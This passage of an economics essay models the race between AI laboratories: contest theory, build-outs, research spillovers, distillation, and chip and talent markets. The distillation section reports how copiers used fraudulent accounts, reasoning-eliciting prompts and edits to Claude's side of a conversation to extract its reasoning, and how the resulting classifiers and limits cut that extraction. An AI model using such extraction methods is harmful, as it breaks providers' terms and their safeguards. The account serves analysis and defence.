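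Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, showed that even slight noise in the follower's observation of the leader's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. Morgan and Várdy obtain a similar result when the follower has to pay to observe that choice. In equilibrium, the follower can work out what the leader will do, so it will not pay even a small fee to check. The leader therefore cannot influence the follower and does best to choose as it would in a simultaneous contest. Applied to the two-stage model, this reasoning gives the same outcome as when rivals choose all their inputs at once.

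Other work limits this result. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the follower choose how accurate a signal to buy and finds an equilibrium in which commitment keeps its full value. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that commitment also regains its value if players make mistakes instead of reasoning perfectly. The second finding matters for AI because no laboratory can deduce a competitor's budget from first principles, which is why estimates like Epoch AI's are needed.

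The value of committing early also depends on what the follower observes. Morgan and Várdy compare observing effort with observing its results, as when a long jumper sees the distance of the previous jump. Results include luck, which the follower cannot deduce, so the follower will pay a small cost to learn them and the leader's commitment keeps its value. A data centre reveals a laboratory's effort and a released model reveals its results, so a strong release may influence rivals more than an announcement of future construction.

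### Do build-outs discourage rivals or provoke them?

In theory, whether a build-out provokes or discourages a rival's spending depends on who is ahead. Morgan and Várdy set out the standard pattern, in which a player's best effort rises with its rival's while the player is ahead, peaks when they are level, and falls once the player is behind. With a single input, r = 1 and a prize of $100 billion, if a laggard raises its commitment from $9 billion to $16 billion, the leader's best reply rises from $21 billion to $24 billion. If an equal rival raises its commitment from $25 billion to $50 billion, the best reply falls from $25 billion to about $21 billion. A laboratory would have to commit the entire $100 billion to make its rival give up.

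Evidence from other industries suggests that provocation is common when there are few competitors. Christensen and Caves (1997), in *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, studied which announced expansions North American firms later abandoned. Unexpected announcements by rivals made firms more likely to abandon their own expansions in the less concentrated of the eleven industries, but more likely to finish them in the more concentrated ones. The leading group of AI developers is small, which makes it more like the concentrated industries.

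*Lumpy Capacity Investment and Disinvestment Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) models two firms that add capacity in large units, compete on price, and can later withdraw some of that capacity. While their capacities are similar, the firms race to build more. Once one gets ahead, building stops, and the firm that is behind starts to withdraw capacity so that prices can recover. Such races are more likely when products are similar, when firms can recover much of their investment, and when capacity wears out quickly. If firms could never withdraw capacity, they would foresee a permanent glut and have no reason to start the race.

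The model's predictions fit two industries that otherwise look alike. British brick makers cannot safely switch off a kiln, and they seem to have avoided building too much capacity. North American newsprint producers could convert their machines to make other paper, and they raced to add capacity. AI developers probably resemble the newsprint producers, since much of their compute is rented and chips become outdated quickly. The comparison is limited because excess capacity in these industries mainly lowers prices, whereas spare AI compute can also be used for research.

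Laboratory experiments also cast doubt on discouragement. Hoertnagl, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2023) ran multi-stage contests between participants with different costs. Low-cost participants spent less against weak opponents, roughly as theory predicts, but high-cost participants did not spend less against stronger opponents and sometimes spent more. If companies behave like these participants, one that pays more for chips than its rivals may keep racing when the model predicts it will cut back.

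Theory predicts the sharpest discouragement when players watch each other continuously and face a deadline. In *To Fight or to Give Up?*, effort is high while two players are tied and collapses when one takes the lead. AI developers observe each other's releases, but they have no agreed finishing date, and a new method can reverse a lead.

AI developers' behavior so far does not look like discouragement, but it is weak evidence about rivalry. OpenAI has committed to spend roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic, which started with less compute, has also moved to secure more. Epoch AI attributes this to rapidly growing demand for Anthropic's models, which would have justified more chips with or without a larger competitor. To tell whether developers are responding to rivals or to demand, researchers would need to compare rivals' orders before and after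 an announcement that surprised them but contained no new information about demand.

### Cancelled contracts and rented chips

Arbatskaya and Mialon's result also requires the early choices to be final. With two stages, the favourite buys more compute than it will want once hiring begins, to discourage its rival. In the example with a twofold price gap, its last dollar of compute is then worth only 90 cents to it. If it could cancel part of a contract and recover more than that, it would do so, and a rival that expected this would not be discouraged. With a fivefold gap, the threshold is 82 cents. A contract with a large cancellation fee is therefore a stronger commitment than a larger contract that is easy to cancel.

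OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. The provider makes the irreversible investment, and the laboratory is bound only by its contract. An outsider who sees a data centre under construction can be fairly sure that someone will use it, but not that the laboratory named in the announcement will.

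Rented compute undermines a different assumption, that a laboratory cannot add more of the early input later. The weaker rival in the two-stage model buys less compute than it will want when hiring begins. With the twofold price gap, it would then buy more unless late compute cost it at least 12 percent more than early compute. With the fivefold gap, the premium would have to be at least 28 percent. Anthropic's share prospectus describes short-term compute as significantly more expensive than compute under multi-year deals, so the premium may well be high enough to keep early commitments important. The premium would shrink if a slump in demand left many data centres with idle chips.

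A laboratory that has built too much capacity can also rent it to its rivals. SpaceX expanded its data centres rapidly, then changed its business model to rent some of the capacity to others, including Anthropic and Google. This resembles the end of a race in Besanko and colleagues' model, where the firm that falls behind withdraws capacity. But while a converted machine no longer adds to newsprint capacity, a rented data centre adds to the compute of the laboratories that are ahead, so an unsuccessful build-out can strengthen the rivals it was meant to overtake.

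## Copying, leaks and distillation between rivals

A laboratory cannot use a data centre for its own research while renting it out, but two laboratories can use the same idea at once. Competitors learn of research results from papers, gossip, new recruits and the outputs of released models. Part of what a laboratory spends to get ahead therefore also helps its rivals.

### When each side learns from the other

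The simplest model lets a fixed fraction φ of each rival's research, the spillover rate, also count for the other. If the rivals pay for efforts x1 and x2, their effective efforts are

z1 = x1 + φ·x2 and z2 = x2 + φ·x1,

and the odds are (z1/z2)^r.

Suppose the rivals are level. If rival 1 raises its spending by one percent, its own effective effort rises by 1/(1 + φ) percent, but rival 2's also rises, by φ/(1 + φ) percent. Only the difference affects the odds, so the decisiveness of spending near equality is

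r·(1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

At φ = 0.3 this is 54 percent of r, and each rival's spending falls in the same proportion, to 54 percent of r·v/4. The table uses r = 1 and the usual prize of $100 billion, with sums in billions of dollars.

| Spillover rate φ | Decisiveness of spending | Spending of each rival | What each keeps on average | Effective research, relative to no leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 100% |
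| 0.1 | 0.82 | 20.5 | 29.5 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 13.5 | 36.5 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 8.3 | 41.7 | 50% |

Research falls less than spending because each rival also uses part of the other's work.

A value of 0.3 for φ does not seem implausibly high. Epoch AI cites a study of other industries in which a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when firms with similar technology do 10 percent more research. At φ = 0.3, 10 percent more research by an equal rival raises a laboratory's effective research by 2.3 percent. This comparison doesn't show that 0.3 is correct, because the study measures market value rather than research effort.

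### When only the follower copies

If the leader has nothing to learn from the follower, z1 is just x1, and the leader's odds of winning are (x1/(x2 + φ·x1))^r. The follower always has at least φ times the leader's effort, so these odds cannot exceed φ^(−r). At φ = 0.3 and r = 1, the limit is 3.33 to 1, which keeps the leader's chance of winning below 77 percent however much it spends. A leader that spends $100 billion against a follower's $10 billion has a 71 percent chance, and one that spends $1 trillion has a 76 percent chance. Without copying, those chances would be 91 and 99 percent.

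The next table uses the earlier example, in which the follower pays ten times as much for compute and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Who copies (φ = 0.3) | Leader's chance | Spending of each rival | Leader keeps on average | Follower keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 16.0 | 63.9 | 4.0 |
| Only the follower | 64% | 10.4 | 54.0 | 25.1 |
| Both | 66% | 8.6 | 57.5 | 25.2 |

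Epoch AI objects that large laboratories also copy, by reading the literature and studying open models. This makes little difference in this example because the leader does about four times as much research as the follower, so at equal spillover rates the follower has far more to copy. The objection is stronger for a published method that improves everyone's research by the same percentage, because such a method leaves the odds unchanged.

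A leader with this advantage would gain about $10 billion by stopping the follower from copying, while equal rivals gain much less. If two equal rivals copy each other, each keeps $36.5 billion. If one stops its own leaks but goes on copying, it keeps $37.6 billion and its rival keeps $24.6 billion. If both stop their leaks, each keeps $25 billion. Each laboratory does slightly better by stopping its leaks whatever the other does, but when both do so, both end up worse off than if they had let their work leak.

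### Inputs that leak and inputs that do not

A rival can copy what researchers discover but not the chips they use. Suppose that only the researchers' part of composite effort leaks, with a weight of 0.4 and φ = 0.3. The decisiveness of the whole budget is then

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.82

instead of 1. Each of two equal rivals still spends $15 billion on compute but cuts its spending on researchers from $10 billion to $5.4 billion. Compute's share of the budget rises from 60 to 74 percent, so leaks push the race towards hardware.

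Leaks also make budgets harder to interpret. Compute makes up 72 to 75 percent of what MiniMax and Z.ai spend on research compute and staff. Without leaks, that would suggest a weight on compute of a little over 0.7, but a weight of 0.6 would produce the same split if leaks came only from researchers.

The shift is smaller if experimental findings also leak, because most research compute goes into experiments. If only final training runs were safe from copying, and they used a tenth of research compute, decisiveness would fall to 0.57. Experimental compute would then lose as much of its competitive value as researchers do.

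### Helping a rival win or softening its defeat

Copied research might not help a rival win at all. In Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010), in *A generalized Tullock contest*, spillovers change the rivals' payoffs but leave their odds alone. The winner receives a benefit of β1 for each dollar the loser spent, and the loser receives β2 for each dollar the winner spent. At r = 1, two equal rivals each spend

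v/(4 − β1 + β2).

If winners and losers benefit equally, the spillovers cancel and each still spends $25 billion. If only the loser benefits, at a rate of 0.3, each spends $23.3 billion, because losing is less bad. If only the winner benefits at that rate, each spends $27 billion.

An AI laboratory that comes second can still benefit by selling products built on the winner's methods. This kind of copying lowers spending by only 7 percent, compared with 46 percent when copying at the same rate affects the odds of winning. Copying therefore reduces spending by a large amount only if the copied research arrives early enough to change who wins.

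Economists have studied spillovers more often in markets where firms do research to cut their costs and then compete for customers. Hanna, in *R&D Rivalry and Cooperation in Duopoly*, finds that as spillovers grow, firms spend less on research if they compete but more if they cooperate. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, find that technology improves more slowly when firms pool their results but still compete.

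The finding about competing firms agrees with the contest model. The finding about cooperation applies only if better AI has value regardless of who wins. In a contest over a fixed prize, cooperating rivals would spend nothing, because one side's gain is the other's loss.

### Copying takes research of its own

The models so far assume that a laboratory can copy without doing any research. In practice, copying requires people who can recognise a good idea, reconstruct the missing details and make the method work on their own systems. Economists call this ability absorptive capacity. Doing research builds it, which gives a laboratory a second reason to do research.

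One way to include it is to write

z1 = x1 + φ·x1^m·x2^(1−m),

and likewise for rival 2. The exponent m measures how far the amount a laboratory absorbs depends on its own research. At m = 0 this is the earlier model. At m = 1 there is more to copy than anyone can use, and only a laboratory's own research limits what it absorbs. Near equality, the decisiveness of spending becomes

r·[1 − φ·(1 − 2m)]/(1 + φ).

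| Dependence on own research, m (φ = 0.3, r = 1) | Decisiveness of spending | Spending of each rival, $ billion | Effective research, relative to no leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 13.5 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 19.2 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 25.0 | 130% |

Absorptive capacity therefore weakens the dampening. Above m = 0.5, leaks speed up research because the rivals gain more by learning from each other than they lose by cutting their own work.

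The ceiling on the leader's chances also disappears when a follower needs to do its own research to use the leader's. Suppose only the follower copies, and the leader does a hundred times as much research. The leader wins 76 percent of the time at m = 0 and 96 percent at m = 0.5, because the follower does too little research to use much of the leader's.

Chinese developers' spending suggests that copying still requires research. If copying could fully replace research, MiniMax and Z.ai could skip most experiments and put nearly all their research compute into final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that those runs took less than a quarter of it at both companies. The Z.ai figure is weak evidence about distillation, because it ends in mid-2025 and the main public accusation against the company concerns copying by mid-2026. Neither company's figures show how much of its experimentation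 served to absorb other people's ideas.

### Ideas and staff

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay considers three ways a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up: finding new methods faster than the leaders, copying their methods, or training on the outputs of their models. Epoch AI doubts the first.

When a laboratory releases a new system, part of what leaks to rivals is the knowledge that such a system is possible. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The team knew only the outlines of the design, and its version, RoseTTAFold, took about half the computation but was less accurate. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less training compute.

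Even with a perfect description of a method, a follower would still be behind. Epoch AI points out that the follower would have to start a new training run, which might take three months, while the leader kept improving. Researchers also move between organizations, both toward and away from those with more compute. Some leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, while others leave universities with little compute for laboratories with a great deal. A move differs from a leak because the old employer keeps the method but loses the person. If the recruit comes from a close rival, the rival has one fewer researcher and the new employer has one more, which makes the move more decisive than copying a paper.

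### How much distillation saves

Epoch AI considers the third route, distillation, the most promising. The laboratory collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes several such projects but quotes no official recipe. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said the appeal is that a team pays for a difficult answer once and can reuse it many times.

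How well distillation works depends on the skill. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 94 percent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97 percent, and 62 percent on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 72 percent. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84 percent in mathematics but only 34 percent in science.

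Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation cuts the compute needed by several times across a broad range of skills, but the evidence is thin. The open model Olmo 3 beat comparable models after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only part of its method. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from. They perform nearly as well on many tests, but worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

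In the contest, a several-fold saving in compute would help a trailing laboratory considerably but would not close a tenfold gap. At r = 1 and a weight of 0.6, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute and the same staff wins 20 percent of the time. If distillation made its compute go three times as far, its chance would rise to 33 percent, or to 40 percent at five times. The 33 and 40 percent figures are probably too high, because distillation saves compute on training but much less on testing new ideas. Epoch AI adds that models still need large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings, so the copier needs compute for that as well.

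### The four-month lag

Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese developers, who have less compute, so the gap is a rough guide to how far behind compute-poor developers are.

A four-month lag is short given a tenfold gap in compute. If algorithms improve 3.5- to tenfold a year, four months of progress makes up for only about a 1.5- to 2.2-fold shortfall. The remaining difference, roughly five- to sevenfold, is close to the savings Epoch AI attributes to distillation, but copying is not the only possible explanation. The developers' compute also grows during those months, and the gap in training runs may be smaller than the gap in total spending. The lag also compares only released models,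 so it leaves out any that the leaders have not yet released.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

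Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what the copier gained. Although DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest of the three in February, it included prompts that made Claude write out step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training.

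In September, a joint advisory on distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further. It names those three companies as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The advisory is better evidence that the campaigns happened than that the companies depended on them. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out about seven months after R1 and could have contributed only to later versions.

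China's Commerce Ministry rejected the allegations as groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports the ministry's position that distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies use too. The technique is common, as Anthropic itself says. The dispute is mainly about false accounts and broken terms of service, which matter in law but not in the contest model, where an answer is equally useful however the laboratory got it.

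Anthropic also has an interest here, since it competes with these companies and supports export controls. It argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, and that the controls therefore limit copying as well as independent research. This is plausible if copying depends on a laboratory's own research capacity, but a small chip budget may still yield more progress when spent on copying than on discovery.

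### What the defences have achieved

The agencies recommend watching for suspicious accounts, sharing information between companies and subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. American policy has otherwise changed little. As of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

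Companies have done more to prevent distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. The measures mostly protect the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, because distillers gain more from the full reasoning than from summaries. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), a Chinese news report on the defences, says that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 percent of the tasks in a programming benchmark, compared with 71.8 percent for one trained on summaries. New accounts can no longer edit Claude's side of a conversation to extract its reasoning, a classifier blocks other attempts, and accounts that keep trying face tighter limits.

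Cutting the data by 90 percent would not necessarily reduce φ by 90 percent. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, while distilling R1 into smaller models took about 4 billion. After a cut of 90 to 99 percent, a campaign of that size would still yield 1 to 10 billion tokens, and one the size of Alibaba's would yield 15 to 150 billion if its exchanges were the same length. Copying a broad range of frontier skills probably takes more data than the R1 experiment did, but the comparison suggests that distillers had much more than they needed.

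The best outside sign that the defences work is the delay to Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A source quoted by The Business Times blamed the delay partly on the defences, but the model is also very large, at around 3 trillion parameters, so it might have been late anyway.

Protection also costs money. Distillers are paying customers, and Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing their traffic. It warns, too, that they can switch to less protected models. A laboratory that defends itself alone therefore bears the whole cost and may only send the copiers to a competitor.

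### Does a copier stay behind?

In the model with a fixed φ, a copier can overtake the rival it copies. If two equal rivals compete and only one copies, the copier wins 57 percent of the time because it adds the other's research to its own. This result assumes that the two never make the same discovery and that copying helps as much when the copier is ahead as when it is behind.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) instead ties the follower's copying to a share of the gap between it and the leader. A simple version of this idea measures the lag L in months of the leader's progress. Each month the leader moves one month ahead, the follower's own research makes up a fraction g of that, and copying closes a share δ of the gap. The lag settles at

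L = (1 − g)/δ.

Copying alone can then never take the follower past the leader, because it supplies less and less as the gap closes.

Parrack's estimate that the leading American laboratory does research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart suggests a g of about 0.5. A steady lag of four months then implies that copying closes an eighth of the gap each month. If defences halved all copying, the lag would grow to about six months after a year and eventually to eight. If they stopped 90 percent of it, the lag would reach about nine months after a year and keep growing for much longer. The open-model lag over 2027 should therefore give a better idea of how much copying mattered, although it will be hard to separate the effect of reduced copying from that of the new chip restrictions.

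How much a lag hurts the follower depends on the prize. In Gan's model, a one-year lead multiplies the leader's odds of winning by 2.5, so against one rival a four-month lead gives it a 58 percent chance and a nine-month lead gives it 67 percent. A follower that only wants a share of the market can do well from four months behind, especially if it charges less. A follower that has to be first must eventually find something new, though Epoch AI points out that catching up makes it easier to overtake the leader.

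Leaders could also withhold their best models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes a delay before a firm's internal capabilities become visible and start to earn profits. If distillation were the only leak and half of a leader's research had not yet reached a public model, φ would effectively fall from 0.3 to 0.15, and the leader's maximum chance of winning would rise from 77 to 87 percent. But a leader that withholds a model gives up the revenue that pays for its chips.

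So far, rivals have been able to distill from some of the strongest released models. The agencies accuse Moonshot of training Kimi-K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes only one case involving the company's most capable models, those of the Fable or Mythos class, and it was a case of distillation.

Withholding a model doesn't stop information from leaking through departing staff or rumours. Preventing those leaks requires internal secrecy, which slows a laboratory's own research because its researchers can't freely discuss their work. Suppose two laboratories have equal budgets and copy each other at φ = 0.3, and one can halve what leaks to its rival by limiting what each of its researchers knows. This improves its odds only if the limits slow its own research by less than about 18 percent.

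## Scarce chips and researchers, and who receives the money

A laboratory that keeps its ideas secret still has to buy chips and hire researchers in the same markets as its rivals. In most of the contests above, each rival could buy as much as it liked at a constant price. But it takes years to build chip factories and train experienced researchers, so in a short race much of the extra spending may go into higher prices.

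### When supply cannot grow

Suppose the supply of input k is fixed at X units, and two equal rivals each take its price as given. Each spends r·a_k·v/4 on the input whatever it costs. The price settles where their combined spending buys exactly X units:

c_k = r·a_k·v/(2X).

With r = 1, a prize of $100 billion and a weight of 0.6 on compute, the two laboratories together spend $30 billion on chips. If a million chips are available, each costs $30,000. If the prize doubles, the laboratories spend $60 billion and the price rises to $60,000 per chip, but each laboratory still gets half a million chips.

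Supply usually rises a little when the price rises. Its elasticity, ε, is the percentage increase in quantity supplied when the price rises by one percent. In *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Basic Team Sports Leagues*, Madden (2010) models two clubs competing for the same pool of players. If the clubs spend a total of E on players, the price of talent is proportional to E^(1/(1+ε)) and the amount they hire is proportional to E^(ε/(1+ε)). The last column below shows how much of the spending is above the minimum suppliers would have accepted for the same quantity.

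| Supply elasticity | Price rise when the prize doubles | Quantity rise | Share of spending above suppliers' minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 26% | 67% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 50% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% | 33% |
| Infinity | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If compute is fixed but researchers are plentiful, doubling the prize doubles each side's staff and raises its research effort by 32 percent at σ = 1. The odds stay even in every case.

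Madden also considers clubs that set budgets and know that their own spending moves the price. With a fixed prize, they spend the same amount as clubs that ignore this effect. Suppose supply is fixed and one of two equal rivals spends one percent more. The price rises by half a percent, so the rival that spends more gets half a percent more of the input and the other gets half a percent less. The ratio between them changes by one percent, as it would if the price had not moved.

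Inelastic supply also weakens the effect of a tax on chips. Jensen and colleagues asked whether expensive compute makes AI safer, but a tax cannot raise the price laboratories pay for compute if supply is fixed. Laboratories already pay as much as they are willing to for those chips, so the sellers bear the whole tax. At a supply elasticity of 0.5, a tax that takes half of what buyers pay raises their price by 26 percent and cuts the quantity by 21 percent.

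### Transfers and real costs

In the usual example, the rivals spend $50 billion competing for $100 billion. Tullock would have counted that $50 billion as a loss to society. This is right if the money pays for labour, materials and electricity that could have produced something else. If it only raises the price of chips that would have existed anyway, it is a transfer from the laboratories to their suppliers.

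Company accounts show roughly how the money is split. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. Out of every $100 in sales, about $25 covered the cost of the products, $8 covered research and other operating expenses, and the remaining $67 was operating profit.

Some of the $25 is profit for Nvidia's suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 52 percent at the start of 2024. SK hynix, which makes the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, had an operating margin of 80 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Nam 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). If memory were 63 percent of Nvidia's costs and earned that margin, another $13 of every $100 would be profit, bringing the total to about $80. The $13 is probably too high, because Nvidia's costs also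 include servers and networking equipment. But the total leaves out the profits of other suppliers, such as the chip manufacturer TSMC.

The race can waste a lot even when chip sellers make large profits. If a laboratory outbids a hospital for a chip, society loses whatever the hospital would have done with it, however little the chip cost to make. Most chips have other potential users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The five laboratories with the most compute probably used less than half. Much of what laboratories pay for chips therefore reflects a loss to other users.

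Transfers can also become real costs later. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter, which added nothing to the supply of chips. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won for the year, but it also expects to invest much more in 2027, when a new factory opens in Yongin, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'*, a Korean report on the results. The factory uses up real resources, and so do companies' efforts to win some of Nvidia's profit. Tullock's argument about competition for monopoly profits applies to those efforts too.

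The distinction changes what a compute treaty would achieve. In the earlier example, a ban saved two equal laboratories $30 billion between them. If the chips already exist and have no other use, suppliers lose the same $30 billion and society saves nothing. If other users would buy the chips, society gains whatever those users can do with them. In either case the ban may lower chip prices, so chip makers have a reason to oppose it.

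### What happened to scientists' pay

The classic evidence on research labour comes from *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998). Most research spending goes to salaries, and the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay. Using data from a large American household survey, Goolsbee found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely tied to defence.

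*Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article on research funding, reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not get these raises. A general rise in engineers' pay is therefore less likely to explain the result.

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how much research government research funding produces may be 30 to 50 percent too high, because roughly a quarter to a third of the apparent increase in research was an increase in pay. Private employers also had to pay more for the same people, so the government's spending displaced some private research.

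The same would happen in a race with a fixed number of researchers. Suppose two equal laboratories each spend $10 billion on staff, and a government gives one of them another $10 billion for hiring. If the other laboratory does not change its spending, pay rises by half. The subsidised laboratory gets a third more researchers, all of them from its rival, which loses a third of its staff. The odds move to 1.32 to 1 in the subsidised laboratory's favour.

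Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, asks whether governments should increase the supply of scientists and engineers instead of the demand for them. In this example, ten percent more researchers would lower pay by about nine percent, so each laboratory could employ ten percent more staff for the same money.

Goolsbee's evidence concerns American scientists in the last century. AI laboratories can recruit from other countries and neighbouring fields, so the supply of competent engineers is probably more elastic. Far fewer people have already led the training of a frontier model. AI may limit pay for some of the other researchers, since no laboratory would pay a person more than it costs to run an AI that does the same work. Money that now goes to those researchers would then go to chip makers.

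### Buying an input to keep it from a rival

When supply is fixed, a laboratory may want a chip partly because its rival would otherwise get it. If rival 1 takes one unit of input k that would have gone to rival 2, its expected prize rises by about

r·a_k·p1·p2·v·(1/x1 + 1/x2).

The term 1/x1 comes from having more of the input, and 1/x2 comes from the rival having less. The two terms are equal when the rivals have the same amount of the input, so the gain doubles if the extra input would otherwise have gone to the rival. In the usual example, one percent more compute is worth $150 million to a laboratory if the chips are newly made, and $300 million if they would otherwise have gone to its rival.

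Denying chips to a rival matters most to a leader. If rival 1 has ten times as much compute as rival 2, a newly made chip is worth ten times as much to rival 2, which should therefore be able to outbid rival 1. But if each knows that the other will get any chip it does not buy, the chip is worth the same to both, and rival 2 loses its bidding advantage.

The motive is stronger still for large purchases. Suppose a laboratory with half of a fixed stock of chips raises its share to 90 percent. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 79 percent, a gain worth $28.9 billion. If it instead bought the same number of new chips and the rival kept its half of the original stock, its chance would rise only to 59 percent, a gain worth $8.7 billion.

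Sports economists have argued for years about whether clubs think this way. In the traditional model, a club assumes that any player it hires is one fewer for its opponent. Szymanski (2004), in *Professional Team Sports Are Only a Game*, argued that a club should take its opponent's choice as given. Eckard (2006), in *Comment*, defended the traditional assumption, under which the supply of players in a given season is fixed. In Madden's equations, two equal clubs pay twice as much for talent under the traditional assumption as under Szymanski's.

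A newer model, in *Bidding for Talent in Sport* (Burguet and Sákovics, 2019), avoids the dispute by treating each player separately. Each club's bid takes into account whether the player would otherwise join a competitor. BSE Focus' *Win and let win*, a summary of this work, gives the example of Real Madrid paying more for a player because Atlético is also bidding. The model seems to describe hiring a famous researcher better than buying standard chips, because a laboratory often knows which competitor has made the other offer.

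The strength of a company's motive to buy chips to keep them from a rival depends on how many the rival would otherwise get. OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If other buyers took the chips that Anthropic declined in proportion to what they already had, OpenAI would get roughly an eighth of them. Denial would then raise the value of a chip to Anthropic by about 12 percent when the two companies are level, compared with 100 percent if they were the only buyers.

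That could change. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies together start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their holdings each year while the world total triples. They would hold about 80 percent of the total within five years. If they split that share equally, each would get two thirds of the chips the other declined, so keeping chips from the rival would raise a chip's value by 67 percent.

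### Hoarding, contracts and hiring from rivals

The crudest way to deny rivals chips is to buy the chips and leave them idle. This rarely makes sense, because a laboratory gains more by using them. A laboratory that lacked the electricity to run them could leave them idle, but it could usually rent them to a company that is not a close competitor.

Long contracts can have a similar effect on rivals without leaving any chips idle. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended share prospectus (S-1) lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of this, $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the minimum payments at about $121 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and about $45 billion for Microsoft.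 Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company reserves computing capacity because a shortage would send customers to competitors. He also said that it plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it expects. A laboratory trying to keep compute from OpenAI or other rivals would more likely order too much. Rivals cannot use the capacity that Anthropic has reserved, whatever its motive.

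Contracts also leave less supply for latecomers. SK hynix has sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to 14 large customers under long-term agreements. If half of all supply is under contract, a new order for 10 percent of total supply takes a fifth of what remains. Nvidia has been reserving supply too, and its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These orders help Nvidia meet demand but leave less for competing chip designers.

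SpaceXAI's rental of data centres to Anthropic moved compute directly between competitors. The deal covers all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of a second centre. Suppose each company starts with the compute Epoch AI estimates it had at the end of 2025, with r = 1 and a weight of 0.6. Moving 300,000 chips from SpaceXAI to Anthropic then raises Anthropic's odds against SpaceXAI from 1.5:1 to 2.5:1. Renting the same amount from a company outside the race would have raised them only to 1.7:1. SpaceXAI agreed to the deal and was building more capacity, so it may not have cared much about this effect.

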